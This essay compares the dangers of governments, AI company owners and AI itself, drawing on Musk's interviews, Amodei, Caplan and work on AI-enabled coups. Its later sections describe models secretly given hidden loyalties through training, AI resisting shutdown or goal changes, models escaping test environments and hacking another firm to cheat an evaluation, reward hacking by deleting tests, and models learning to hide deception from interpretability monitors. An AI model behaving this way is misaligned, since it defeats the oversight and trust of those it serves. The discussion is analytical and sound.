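A sensible agency would skip the millions of cameras pointed at empty car parks at night, run a cheap model over the rest, and send the few interesting frames to a better model. Using a frontier model for everything, by contrast, would cost nearly as much as the defence budget.

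East Germany used people for this work. In 1989 the Stasi, its secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 189,000 informers in a country of about 16.4 million. That was one staff member for every 180 people, or one staff member or informer for every 59. The same ratios in the United States, with about 340 million people, would mean 1.9 million staff and 3.9 million informers. At $100,000 each, the staff alone would cost $190 billion a year, about six times the cost of the cameras, and any of them could leak secrets as Snowden did.

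Comparing cameras to Stasi informers overstates what cameras can do in one respect, because an informer could sit in a friend's kitchen and hear what the friend thought of the government. But people now write down much of what they think, and text costs far less to process than video. In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, Patrick McKenzie gives the example of the reports of suspicious activity that American banks send to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office. FinCEN receives about 4 million a year and reads almost none of them. If a report averages 2,000 tokens, a model that costs ten cents per million tokens could read a year's reports for $800.

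The calculation leaves out access to the footage and the model's mistakes. Most cameras belong to shops and homeowners, so a government would have to get their footage, by law or otherwise, and pay to move and store it. A model that wrongly flagged only one frame in a million would still produce about 864,000 false alarms a day. That would overwhelm an honest police force, which has to check each one, but it might not matter to a government that only wanted people to be afraid.

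Automating arrests would cost much more than automating surveillance. Musk told Patel that the third version of Optimus was the right one for producing about a million robots a year. At that rate, two years of production would equal the number of police officers and active-duty soldiers in the United States, which is roughly 2 million. It's doubtful for now that the robots could do the same work, since a robot that can carry parts around a factory can't necessarily arrest anybody. The claim that machines could replace people is therefore well supported for informers but still mostly a forecast for soldiers.

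### Why such a regime might last

Most tyrannies end, but the case that governments are the greatest danger is stronger if the next one might not. The economist Bryan Caplan explains how that could happen in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. Econlib (2005) had already published extracts from it.

Caplan starts from the fact that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. He asks whether such regimes are bound to fail or the world was lucky.

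Caplan's answer is that a regime survives its founder's death only if the next leader believes in it as much as the founder did. The regime can try to ensure this by keeping candidates away from foreign ideas, but a country that shuts out the world falls behind rivals that don't. So it has to let its future leaders see how other people live, and some of them lose faith. He concludes that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession", and that the great political danger is movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals to fall behind.

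AI could help a regime with both parts of this dilemma. A ruler could use it to study every possible successor's private messages over years to learn what they really believe, or could leave behind a system that keeps carrying out the founder's orders. Such a system would be a state-owned version of the "immortal dictator" Musk described in 2018. And if AI does the research, a country might keep up with its rivals without letting its scientists and officials mix with foreigners. Amodei raises a related possibility, in which several powers have advanced AI and none can conquer the others. That would prevent a world government, but he points out that each power could still repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with.

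If that is right, Caplan's political safeguard is weaker than he thought, because rival states would no longer put the same pressure on one another. People could still move from one state to another, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes world government partly because people could not "vote with their feet" against it. But people watched by cameras and guarded by robots might not be able to leave an ordinary state either.

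Caplan's reasoning also counts against Musk's 2014 call for international oversight of AI. Econlib (2008) quotes Caplan as arguing that turning to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could enable totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. An international regulator is far from a world government, but one that could enforce its rules on every country would need some of the same powers.

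Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years, and last for a thousand or more, at 5 per cent. He admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork, and he made the estimate before modern AI. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, considers AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons in its more recent *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, and thinks they might soon make a totalitarian state stable. The organisation still hesitates to rank stable totalitarianism among the very most important problems, because it seems less likely than some other catastrophes. Musk could reply that he never said suppression had to be permanent or worldwide. Suppression that is temporary or limited to some countries is more likely, but a regime that falls after twenty years is much less bad than one that never falls.

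### Whom Amodei fears most

In his essay, published shortly before Musk's interview, Amodei went one by one through those who might use AI to seize or entrench power. He looked at who has the most access to AI, who starts with the most political power and who has a history of repression.

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger. China is second only to the United States in AI, its government is autocratic, and it already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI industries come next. They normally have safeguards against turning the army and the intelligence services on their own citizens, but Amodei thinks AI could get round these because it needs so few people to operate it, and he adds that some democracies are already letting them erode. Third are undemocratic countries that don't make frontier models but host large data centres, which they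 could seize and use. AI companies come last, and Amodei calls it "somewhat awkward" to name them as a danger when he heads one.

Governments take three of the four places, and Amodei's reason for putting companies last is close to Musk's. Companies have the models, the chips and hundreds of millions of users, but they lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", so much of what an AI autocracy requires would be illegal for them or at least look very suspicious. This amounts to saying that they lack the state's monopoly on violence. The conclusion also suits both men, since they run AI companies, although Amodei says the governance of such companies "deserves a lot of scrutiny" and suggests that they publicly promise not to build up private military hardware or use their products for propaganda.

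Musk and Amodei disagree more about what kind of government to fear. Musk spoke about government in general, as one very large corporation. Amodei thinks it matters enormously which government has the AI, so he wants to deny China advanced chips and to arm democracies, using AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out mass domestic surveillance and mass propaganda, but considers fully autonomous weapons a harder case because a democracy might need them to defend itself. Musk's view implies that this would give the most dangerous technology to the most dangerous kind of organisation, whereas Amodei's implies that refusing to do so would leave it to the worst government.

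Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, has taken the argument for arming democracies further. According to Gizmodo, he acknowledged that surveillance carries huge dangers but said "you will have far fewer rights if America's not in the lead". Without Amodei's exceptions, that reasoning would justify almost anything a government wanted to do at home, as long as China might do it first.

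*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges the ranking from the other side. It argues that authoritarianism describes how a government treats its own people, while the threat to other countries depends on whether the government is aggressive. Amodei himself admits that the Chinese are the most likely victims of their government's AI. This is a fair objection to using Chinese repression to justify an American arms programme. But it doesn't make people in China any safer, and Musk told Patel that he feared a government suppressing its own population.

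Amodei's list is narrower than Musk's claim. He ranks only the people and organisations that might misuse AI to take power, and discusses the risk from AI systems themselves in a separate part of the essay. He does think the seizure of power deserves more worry, probably substantially more, than misuse by individuals and small groups. He therefore supports Musk against those who mainly fear companies or terrorists, but he does not say whether governments are more dangerous than AI itself.

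### How many people governments have killed

People who share Musk's view of the state often appeal to the record of the twentieth century. The political scientist R. J. Rummel spent much of his career counting murders by governments, which he called "democide". The term covers massacres, deadly labour camps and deliberate famines, but not deaths in battle. In his 1994 book *Death by Government*, he estimated that democide killed about 169 million people from 1900 to 1987, several times his count of battle deaths. He later raised the estimate to about 262 million, mainly because he decided to count China's famine under Mao as democide and greatly increased his estimate for colonial rule.

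Rummel's total can grow by more than half in this way, so it is only a rough estimate. He collected published estimates of varying quality and worked out a middle value, so a few very high figures could raise the result. He attributed about 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union, far more than most historians have found since its archives opened. The historian Tomislav Dulić examined his figures for Tito's Yugoslavia and concluded that they were much too high because Rummel had relied on poor sources. Whether famine deaths belong in the count depends on what officials knew and wanted, and historians still argue about that.

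Musk's case doesn't depend on the higher figures. Caplan gives more than 100 million civilian deaths under totalitarian governments in the twentieth century, and even half of that would be an enormous number. Spread over the century, Caplan's figure is about 1 million deaths a year, and Rummel's original total works out at about 1.9 million. The United Nations counted about 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021, when the world had far more people.

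However, human beings carried out all of these killings. Stalin, Hitler and Mao found enough people to obey them, so the power to refuse did little to restrain them when people needed it most. If human soldiers and officials prevented so little, replacing them with machines would change less than the argument assumes. The best answer is that refusal seems to matter most near the end of a regime, when the people who keep it going stop believing in it, as in Leipzig. If so, AI might do more to prolong the worst years than to make them worse.

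Caplan's explanation of the brutality makes the death toll harder to use as a forecast. He argues that rulers needed only a small fraction of it to stay in power and used most of it to turn ordinary selfish people into willing servants, which took terror on a huge scale. A ruler who can see trouble coming and stop it early may have less need for terror. So a government that uses AI to suppress its people might kill far fewer of them than Stalin did and last much longer, and a count of the dead would miss most of what was wrong with it.

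### Weak states and private force

Counting only the people whom governments kill also leaves out those whom they save. Where the state is weak, militias and gangs kill people, and others die because nobody runs the hospitals or distributes food. Thomas Hobbes wanted a sovereign to prevent this kind of disorder. After Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, fighting and famine killed very many people. The homicide figure of 458,000 comes from a world in which nearly every country has police, and nobody knows how high it would be without them. AI may strengthen this objection, because private individuals can also use it for violence and crime, and somebody has to stop them.

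Musk's defenders can accept all this. The state can be the most dangerous organisation because it is the strongest, and people may need a strong organisation to protect them from the others. They should therefore want the state limited rather than weak, and Musk did ask for limited government. Rummel's interpretation of his own figures supports this argument, because he found that democracies had murdered far fewer people than dictatorships and blamed the killing on unchecked power rather than on government as such. But if he is right, Musk's description of government as "the biggest and worst corporation" is too crude, because it puts democracies such as Denmark in the same category as dictatorships such as North Korea.

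AI will probably make it harder to limit a government without weakening it. Detectives who looked for murderers and secret police who looked for dissidents used to be different people with different files, so a country could have detectives without secret police. A model that can find a kidnapper's car on 100 million cameras can also find a protester's car if someone asks it to.

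## The case that companies and their owners are the greater danger

People who fear companies more than governments point out that police who want a model to find a protester's car usually get it from a company, at least for now. The company's staff had the model first, and they can often change how it behaves after the police have come to rely on it. Whoever builds the most capable AI has its power before any government does, and the head of a company answers to far fewer people than a president does.

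OpenAI's founders once expected the technology to reach the government last. In a July 2017 email to Musk, published by OpenAI (2024), co-founder Greg Brockman listed the stages as a nonprofit, then a company, and finally a "Government project (when: ??)".

About 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election, and Congress and the courts can still limit what the winner does. Before SpaceX merged with xAI, Musk owned less than half of the company but held about 79 per cent of the votes, according to its filings with the Federal Communications Commission. The other shareholders together could not have outvoted him.

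### How a few people could seize power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways one person or a small group might use AI to take over a country.

One danger is that AI could give a single person a loyal workforce. A chief executive plotting against a government today needs engineers, lawyers and hackers, who might refuse or reveal the plot, just as a ruler needs police and soldiers. AI systems that obeyed whoever was in charge could replace them all.

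Another risk is that someone who controls a model's training might give it a hidden loyalty, teaching it to serve one person secretly while behaving normally in every test. An army could buy the model, put it in its drones and robots, and not discover the loyalty until the day of a coup. Since models increasingly help build other models, one with a hidden loyalty might also pass it on to its successors.

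The last is exclusive access. A company that used AI to speed up its own research might get well ahead of everyone else and keep the best system for itself. Without needing to tamper with the model, its leaders would then have the equivalent of thousands of first-rate strategists and hackers, while the people trying to stop them had weaker AI.

Davidson and colleagues apply all this to heads of state as well as to heads of companies. A president could insist that the army's AI obey the president personally instead of the law, or could take the best model and keep it from the legislature and the opposition. But presidents and chief executives start with different advantages:

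| Route | Head of an AI company | Head of state |
|---|---|---|
| A workforce loyal to one person | Can replace staff with AI without asking a legislature | Already commands soldiers and officials, who owe their loyalty to the law |
| Hidden loyalties | Runs the training | Needs accomplices at a developer, or a state laboratory |
| Exclusive access | Has it until the company releases the model | Has to buy, order or seize it |

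The company's head is better placed to begin a coup but worse placed to finish one, because finishing it requires control of the streets and the ministries, and a company has no soldiers. It would have to build a secret loyalty to its head into the machines it sold to the state and hope that nobody found it, or use its lead in AI to trick, bribe or hack its way to control. The danger also depends on one developer getting far ahead. Several are close together now, which makes exclusive access to the most capable systems hard to keep for long, though that could change quickly if AI takes over more of the research.

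### What OpenAI's founders feared in 2017

Musk's colleagues at OpenAI once made a version of this argument about him. By the summer of 2017, the founders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined level at which AI matches or exceeds people. They agreed to create a company, then argued about who would control it.

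On 13 September, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would "change quickly". He would appoint four directors, and his three co-founders would hold three seats. The board would then grow to twelve members, or more likely sixteen, leaving him with a quarter of the influence, which he called his "min comfort level".

A rule in the same email weakened this promise. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment. Once Musk had filled his four seats, the board could not have expanded without the consent of people he had appointed.

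A week later, the researcher Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman for himself and Brockman. They said the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and they thought it would be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. Musk answered the same afternoon that he had had enough and that discussions were over.

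In the email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record, Musk's colleagues also disagree with him about whether staff can restrain an owner. He had apparently told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once the company was really on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual. As in the argument about soldiers who refuse to shoot, their point is that an employee's threat to quit works only as long as the employer needs employees.

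OpenAI's staff did use that power six years later, to overrule the board that oversaw the chief executive. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he was reinstated, and he was back within a week.

OpenAI published the 2017 emails while Musk was suing it, and it had a motive to pick the ones that made him look bad. Sutskever and Brockman were negotiating for their own shares, and they admitted in the same message that the prospect of money had affected their judgement. They also had doubts about Altman and asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

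The two sides gave opposite accounts at the 2026 trial. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*, Musk testified that initial control made sense because he was providing almost all the money, and that it would have been temporary. Altman testified that Musk refused to sign a contract saying so. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman said that when the co-founders asked who would have control after Musk's death, Musk answered something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Caplan thought dictatorships tend to fail because they cannot find a reliable successor. Inheritance gives a family company at least a traditional way to choose one.

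The verdict did not settle any of this, because the case was decided on timing. Scripps News' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* reports that an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. The emails are good evidence that people who worked closely with Musk feared what he might do with sole control, but they can't show what he would have done.

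### Influence over a "robot army"

Musk brought up control again on 22 October 2025, on a call with Tesla's investors. He wanted them to approve a pay package that could be worth $1 trillion and would give him many more votes. He said his main concern was that he might build an enormous robot army and then lose his job. Electrek's *Elon says quiet part out loud* (2025) quotes him as asking, "do I have at least a strong influence over that robot army?" and adding that he does not mean control.

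Nothing suggests he was planning a coup. Optimus carries no weapons, and people use "army" for any large workforce. Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) reports that on the same call Musk said he wanted enough votes to sway decisions, but not so many that nobody could fire him "if I go insane". This is a better answer than the one he gave Patel a few months later, because it relies on other people being able to remove him, not just on his good intentions.

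Fortune (2025) put Musk's stake in Tesla at 13 per cent that July and quoted an earlier post in which he asked for about 25 per cent of the votes before he would make the company a leader in AI and robotics. He had called the same share his minimum comfort level at OpenAI. In November 2025, shareholders approved his pay package, which includes a target of a million robots, with more than three quarters of the vote.

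However, the safeguard exists only at Tesla. Musk told Patel that Grok would organise the Optimus robots and assign their tasks, and Grok belongs to SpaceX, where Musk has had far more of the votes. If Tesla's shareholders dismissed him, their robots might still take instructions from a model he controlled. Tesla could switch to another company's model, but a factory or an army that had built its work around Grok might find that hard. Neither company gives a vote to the people who would have to live among the robots.

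### The changes to Grok's instructions

Developers steer a chatbot partly through its system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before each conversation. They can change it in minutes without retraining the model. Grok's system prompt embarrassed xAI several times in 2025.

In February, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. According to Fortune (2025), he said that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk had played no part in it.

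In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, instructing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts from then on. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also admitted that someone had got round its review process.

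In an official update over the July holiday weekend, xAI told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* The company apologised for "horrific behavior" and blamed outdated code, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. In a fuller explanation, reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI said it had removed lines one at a time to find which ones had caused the behavior. One of those lines described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

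Musk also openly asked for changes to Grok. When it named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, he said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, which is Musk's own view, as WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) notes.

The New York Times checked whether this was part of a pattern by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but to the left on about a third, mostly those on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

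Even if xAI's explanations are completely true, they are not very reassuring to anyone worried about hidden loyalties, because they mean that one employee could, in the middle of the night and without approval, change what a chatbot told the public. The February line was a crude loyalty to two named men. Users caught it because xAI let them read the prompt, but nobody can read a loyalty that way if it comes from training.

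But these episodes also count against the theory. Outsiders noticed within days, the company backed down, and Musk, despite his power over xAI, could not get his own chatbot to agree with him consistently. If an owner has that much trouble making a model express his politics in public, making one serve him in secret may be harder than Davidson and colleagues fear, though methods may well improve.

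DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, proposes that companies disclose when they manually change a model's behaviour because of an executive's decision, and keep records that outsiders can audit. If Musk one day sets the limits on what governments do with robots, as Patel expected, such records would make it harder for him to change those limits quietly.

Some people think Musk's companies already do part of the state's work. A speaker in a Carnegie Endowment discussion counts Starlink's role in Ukraine's war, X's role in public communication and federal agencies' use of xAI's products as functions of sovereignty. This uses "sovereignty" loosely, since a government could eventually replace these suppliers, although a general could not do so in the middle of an offensive.

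### Do corporations have better morality than government?

Musk told Patel that they do. Almost three months later, he asked in court, "do you really want Microsoft controlling artificial general intelligence?", according to Michigan Public (2026). The two remarks are compatible if he thinks Microsoft is bad and government is worse. But according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer spent hours suggesting that Musk's concern for safety grew whenever someone else was in charge. Musk's question about Microsoft at least shows that he does not trust corporate morality in general.

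Organisations don't have a conscience, so the sensible version of Musk's claim is about incentives. Customers who dislike a chatbot can cancel it, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit". Citizens have to emigrate to escape their tax authority, so they rely on what he called "voice", which means complaining and voting. A company that treats its customers badly loses them to rivals and may go bankrupt, and it has to pay damages if it injures someone. Governments face much weaker versions of these pressures, and no modern company has killed people on the scale of Stalin or Mao.

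Being able to leave a company protects only customers who have somewhere else to go. Axios points out that Grok has created sexual images of adults without their consent and explicit images of children. The people in those images could not protect themselves by cancelling a subscription. They have to rely on the law, so a government has to supply one of the main reasons for companies to behave well. Competition would not help much either if one developer had exclusive access to the best AI, and Musk argued in 2017 that competition makes AI companies less careful.

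Tobacco is a hard case for anyone who believes companies act morally, and Musk has used the example himself. Smoking kills more than 7 million people a year, including over a million non-smokers who breathe other people's smoke, according to the World Health Organization. Rummel's first estimate of murders by governments averages about 1.9 million a year. Selling cigarettes to adults is not murder, but a US federal judge found in 2006 that tobacco companies had deceived the public about the danger for decades. The Chinese state owns the world's largest cigarette maker, China National Tobacco, so not all of these deaths can be blamed on private business.

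The companies that look moral today operate under governments that can fine them and imprison their managers, while the governments that look worst had nobody above them. Some of the difference between the two records may therefore come from supervision rather than the kind of organisation. Looking at a company that had an army and very little supervision can help separate the two effects.

### The company that governed Bengal

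Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1661, Charles II gave it the right to make war on non-Christian peoples. Its troops won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. By the early nineteenth century, the company had more than 200,000 soldiers and still had shareholders in London who expected a dividend.

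The Bengal famine of 1769 and 1770 began when the rains failed, but the East India Company kept collecting taxes during it. Estimates of the death toll range from about 1 million to 10 million. A ruler that needed its subjects' goodwill would have had more reason to tax them less.

This case technically fits Weber's definition, because the company fought with the Crown's permission and a state can authorise others to use force without giving up its monopoly. But that distinction made no practical difference to a farmer in Bengal. The soldiers took their orders from the company, letters took months to reach London, and many members of Parliament owned the company's shares. A monopoly on violence separates states from firms only where the state can see what the firm is doing and is willing to stop it.

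Musk could cite the company as proof that government is a corporation "in the limit", since it grew into a government. But the example weakens his claim about morality, because the company had shareholders, directors and accounts throughout, and they did not make it kinder than a king once it had an army.

### What a state can do to a company

Musk's best reply is that the British state eventually took control of the East India Company. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, after the company asked for a loan, and ended its trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833. The Crown took over its territory and army in 1858. States and companies can sue each other, although a company usually has to do so in the state's own courts, and a foreign company can sometimes use an international tribunal. But a state can also tax, regulate or seize a company, which a company can't do to a state. Musk had this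 asymmetry in mind in 2017 when he predicted that governments would take companies' AI "at gunpoint".

Modern governments can also act much faster than Parliament did. In October 2020, Jack Ma, then probably China's best-known businessman, criticised the country's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they had stopped his company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. Ma disappeared from public view for months. His wealth did not protect him, and nobody in China could have done the same to Xi Jinping.

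This reply is strong against an owner who is merely rich, but weaker against one who has built something officials do not understand or cannot do without. Britain took over the East India Company only 101 years after the Battle of Plassey, even though everyone knew the company had an army. A hidden loyalty in an AI model would be harder to see than the company's 200,000 soldiers. A government that depended on one supplier for its satellites, models and robots would also hesitate to seize it in a crisis.

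An owner who succeeded in a coup would become the government and inherit its monopoly on violence. Musk could fairly say that such a person is most dangerous after taking the state. But the coup would have to be stopped earlier, inside a company, and the "crosschecks" Musk recommended between president, Congress and courts don't make anyone responsible for looking there.

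## The case that AI itself is the greater danger

A chief executive who planted a hidden loyalty in a model, or a president who ordered one to spy on the opposition, would be relying on the model to obey. Many researchers doubt that anyone knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably obey. They argue that if such a system has the wrong goals, it matters little who owns it.

### Why the owner might lose too

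Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, make the most uncompromising version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin with training, which adjusts billions of numbers in a model until its answers score well. Developers don't write the model's goals into code, and nobody can yet read those goals from the numbers. Many different goals would produce the same scores in training but different behaviour in situations that training never covered. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human taste. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet food because sugar gave them energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners that give none.

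Proponents also argue that a system with an unintended goal could come into conflict with people without hating them or wanting to rule them, because almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on, has plenty of computers and money, and can stop people from changing the goal. If the system were also much better than people at planning and hacking, it would probably win, and the government that bought it and the company that trained it would lose along with everyone else.

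But ownership stops mattering only if the AI's goals are wrong. If developers learned to make a superhuman system obey, its owner would have more power than any ruler in history, and the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe would become easier. So people who mainly fear owners and people who mainly fear AI disagree about engineering as well as politics. Better methods of making AI obedient would reduce the danger from AI itself but could increase the danger from its owners.

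Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, is less certain of disaster than Yudkowsky and Soares. He thinks the danger comes mostly from building AI that pursues goals and acts on its own. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI, which would explain and predict things without having goals of its own. He also worries about people using AI to seize power. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had more than 100 expert contributors and was published in the same week as Musk's interview. The report found that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. It also found that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities that loss of control would require, but were improving at some of them, such as working for long periods without supervision.

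Tests later in 2026 showed that models sometimes break out of the environments meant to contain them. In one case, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, two OpenAI models hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. This is far less serious than taking over the world, but Yudkowsky and Soares would expect models to break through a barrier to get a good score.

The best objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is that models learn mainly from human writing and may pick up human values from it. Developers can also find and correct mistakes in weaker systems before building stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a weak system's good behaviour is poor evidence about a system strong enough to resist correction, and that people may not get a second attempt with the strong one. The main disagreement is whether evidence from weak systems applies to strong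 ones. It's hard to settle in advance because the decisive test requires the dangerous step of building a strong system.

### How much of this Musk accepts

Musk accepts the part of this case that most people find hardest to believe, that AI could escape human control. In the February interview, he told Patel that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years and that human intelligence would eventually make up less than 1 per cent of all intelligence. If there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological, he said, it would be foolish to expect people to stay in charge. When Patel said this made him a doomer in some sense, Musk said he was just trying to be realistic.

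But he had already seemed to say the opposite when Patel asked why anyone should expect to be safe on Mars if Grok goes "Terminator", since Grok will be on the ship too. Patel assumed that AI was the main risk Musk worried about, and Musk answered, "I'm not sure AI is the main risk I'm worried about." He said the important thing was consciousness. He expected most future intelligence to be artificial, and he thought it was good for intelligence to continue, ideally with human intelligence included.

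Patel asked Musk to confirm that SpaceX's mission was for AI to carry on from Mars even if something happened to the humans. Musk said yes, and added that he was very pro-human and wanted to make sure people were "along for the ride". Musk and Yudkowsky therefore largely agree that AI will be in charge. Yudkowsky thinks this will kill everyone, while Musk thinks it can go well if the AI has the right values.

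### The hope for a curious AI

Musk's plan for giving Grok the right values starts from xAI's mission of understanding the universe. He reasons that an AI with this aim would have to be curious, and would therefore want to find out what becomes of humanity. He thinks it would also spread intelligence and consciousness, because understanding requires both. And it would have to be rigorously truthful with itself, because if it were deluded, it would only think it understood the universe.

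This need for truthfulness is why he fears political correctness could drive an AI insane. He thinks curiosity would make it keep people around. He said Mars is full of rocks and rather boring, and Earth is much more interesting. Killing everyone would free up enough material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, and the AI would lose all the information humanity contains.

Among other objections, Patel said that humans also want to understand the universe but have not set about expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people have created protected zones for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. That is true, but chimpanzees are still endangered and have no say in the size of the zones. Musk has since used the comparison himself. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese edited version of his October conversation with Walter Isaacson, he predicts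 that a superintelligence would treat people like chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them.

Patel also doubted that humans are the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the same atoms. Musk said humans were more interesting than rocks, and that many copies of one robot would add little. Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot. Musk had no real answer. His argument shows at most that an AI would prefer people to rocks or identical robots, but it would have many other choices.

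Patel's strongest objection was that some physicists who worked for the Nazis or the Soviet Union discovered new science, so they must have been truthful about physics, but nobody would want them to keep gaining power. Musk replied that people stuck in a system don't necessarily believe in it, and said the Nazis had put the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun on death row for preferring the moon to weapons. The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in 1944, but it released him after about two weeks, and no court had sentenced him to death. Thousands of concentration camp prisoners died at the underground factory that made his rockets, and his great knowledge of rockets did not stop him from working with the people who ran it. Patel's other example was weaker. He called Werner Heisenberg an enthusiastic Nazi, but Heisenberg never joined the party.

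Patel then turned from values to training. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a program called a verifier checks whether the model has solved a problem and rewards it if so. A model can learn to get the reward without solving the problem, for example by deleting the test it was supposed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. People can catch it now, but Patel doubted that they could once models design rocket engines that no human can check. Musk said "reality is the best verifier", since a badly designed engine blows up. Patel replied that an AI can get the physics right and still lie to people about what it has done, and Musk said that people fool each other all the time.

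Musk is right that bad engineering fails in the physical world, and testing against reality could prevent many kinds of cheating. But such tests would not reveal whether the designer of a working engine had some other purpose. An AI would need a very accurate picture of the world to deceive people well, so truth-seeking in Musk's sense could make a hostile AI more dangerous. Musk acknowledged uncertainty, telling Patel that these were "only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying.

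Mowshowitz objects to the aim itself. He argues that for an AI meant to find out where humanity will go, the easiest answer to obtain is "nowhere", and that an AI meant to understand the universe could rearrange it to make it easier to understand. If the AI made humanity as interesting to itself as possible, people might survive but have a terrible time. More generally, he argues that a powerful system pursues a goal as far as it can, so it isn't enough to show that keeping people around serves the goal better than one or two alternatives.

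Mowshowitz also has doubts about the "debuggers" Musk wants for looking inside a model. He suspects that Musk would train the model on what they reveal, which he calls "The Most Forbidden Technique". A model that is penalized whenever the debugger catches a deceptive thought may stop being deceptive, or it may learn to think in ways the debugger can't detect. Its developers would see the same clean readings in both cases. Musk didn't say whether he would train on the readings, so Mowshowitz is warning about an obvious temptation more than criticizing Musk's plan.

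The plan also needs people to carry it out. Soon after the interview, The Verge quoted a former employee who called safety "a dead org at xAI" and said the loss of the safety team was partly to blame for Grok's sexual content. When Mowshowitz shared some of these quotations on X, Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" and that neither Tesla nor SpaceX has a safety team. Mowshowitz points out that both do. Anonymous former employees may have grudges, but Musk defended having no dedicated safety team and did not claim that xAI had one.

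### Can both of Musk's beliefs be true?

Mowshowitz objects to the government claim because he thinks someone who is sure AI will take over should not rank any other danger above it. If machines are going to run everything, a president with robot police is at most a temporary problem. By the same reasoning, he thinks a person who expected this future would have used his political influence on AI rather than on looking for fraud through DOGE.

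One possible answer is that the danger comes first from states and later from AI. The transcript gives this some support. When Collison asked whether all governments would have robots, Musk said he thought he could foresee the "endpoint" but not the path to it. Suppression would happen on that path. Musk had also told Rogan in 2018 that people using AI against each other was the most likely danger on the way to more serious AI.

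However, this answer makes the danger from governments much smaller than it looked. If people lose control of AI within about ten years, dictators will lose control of it too. The regime that Caplan feared, which might last a thousand years, would then last only until it lost control of its AI. A government could do terrible harm in that time, but perhaps not more than AI itself might do.

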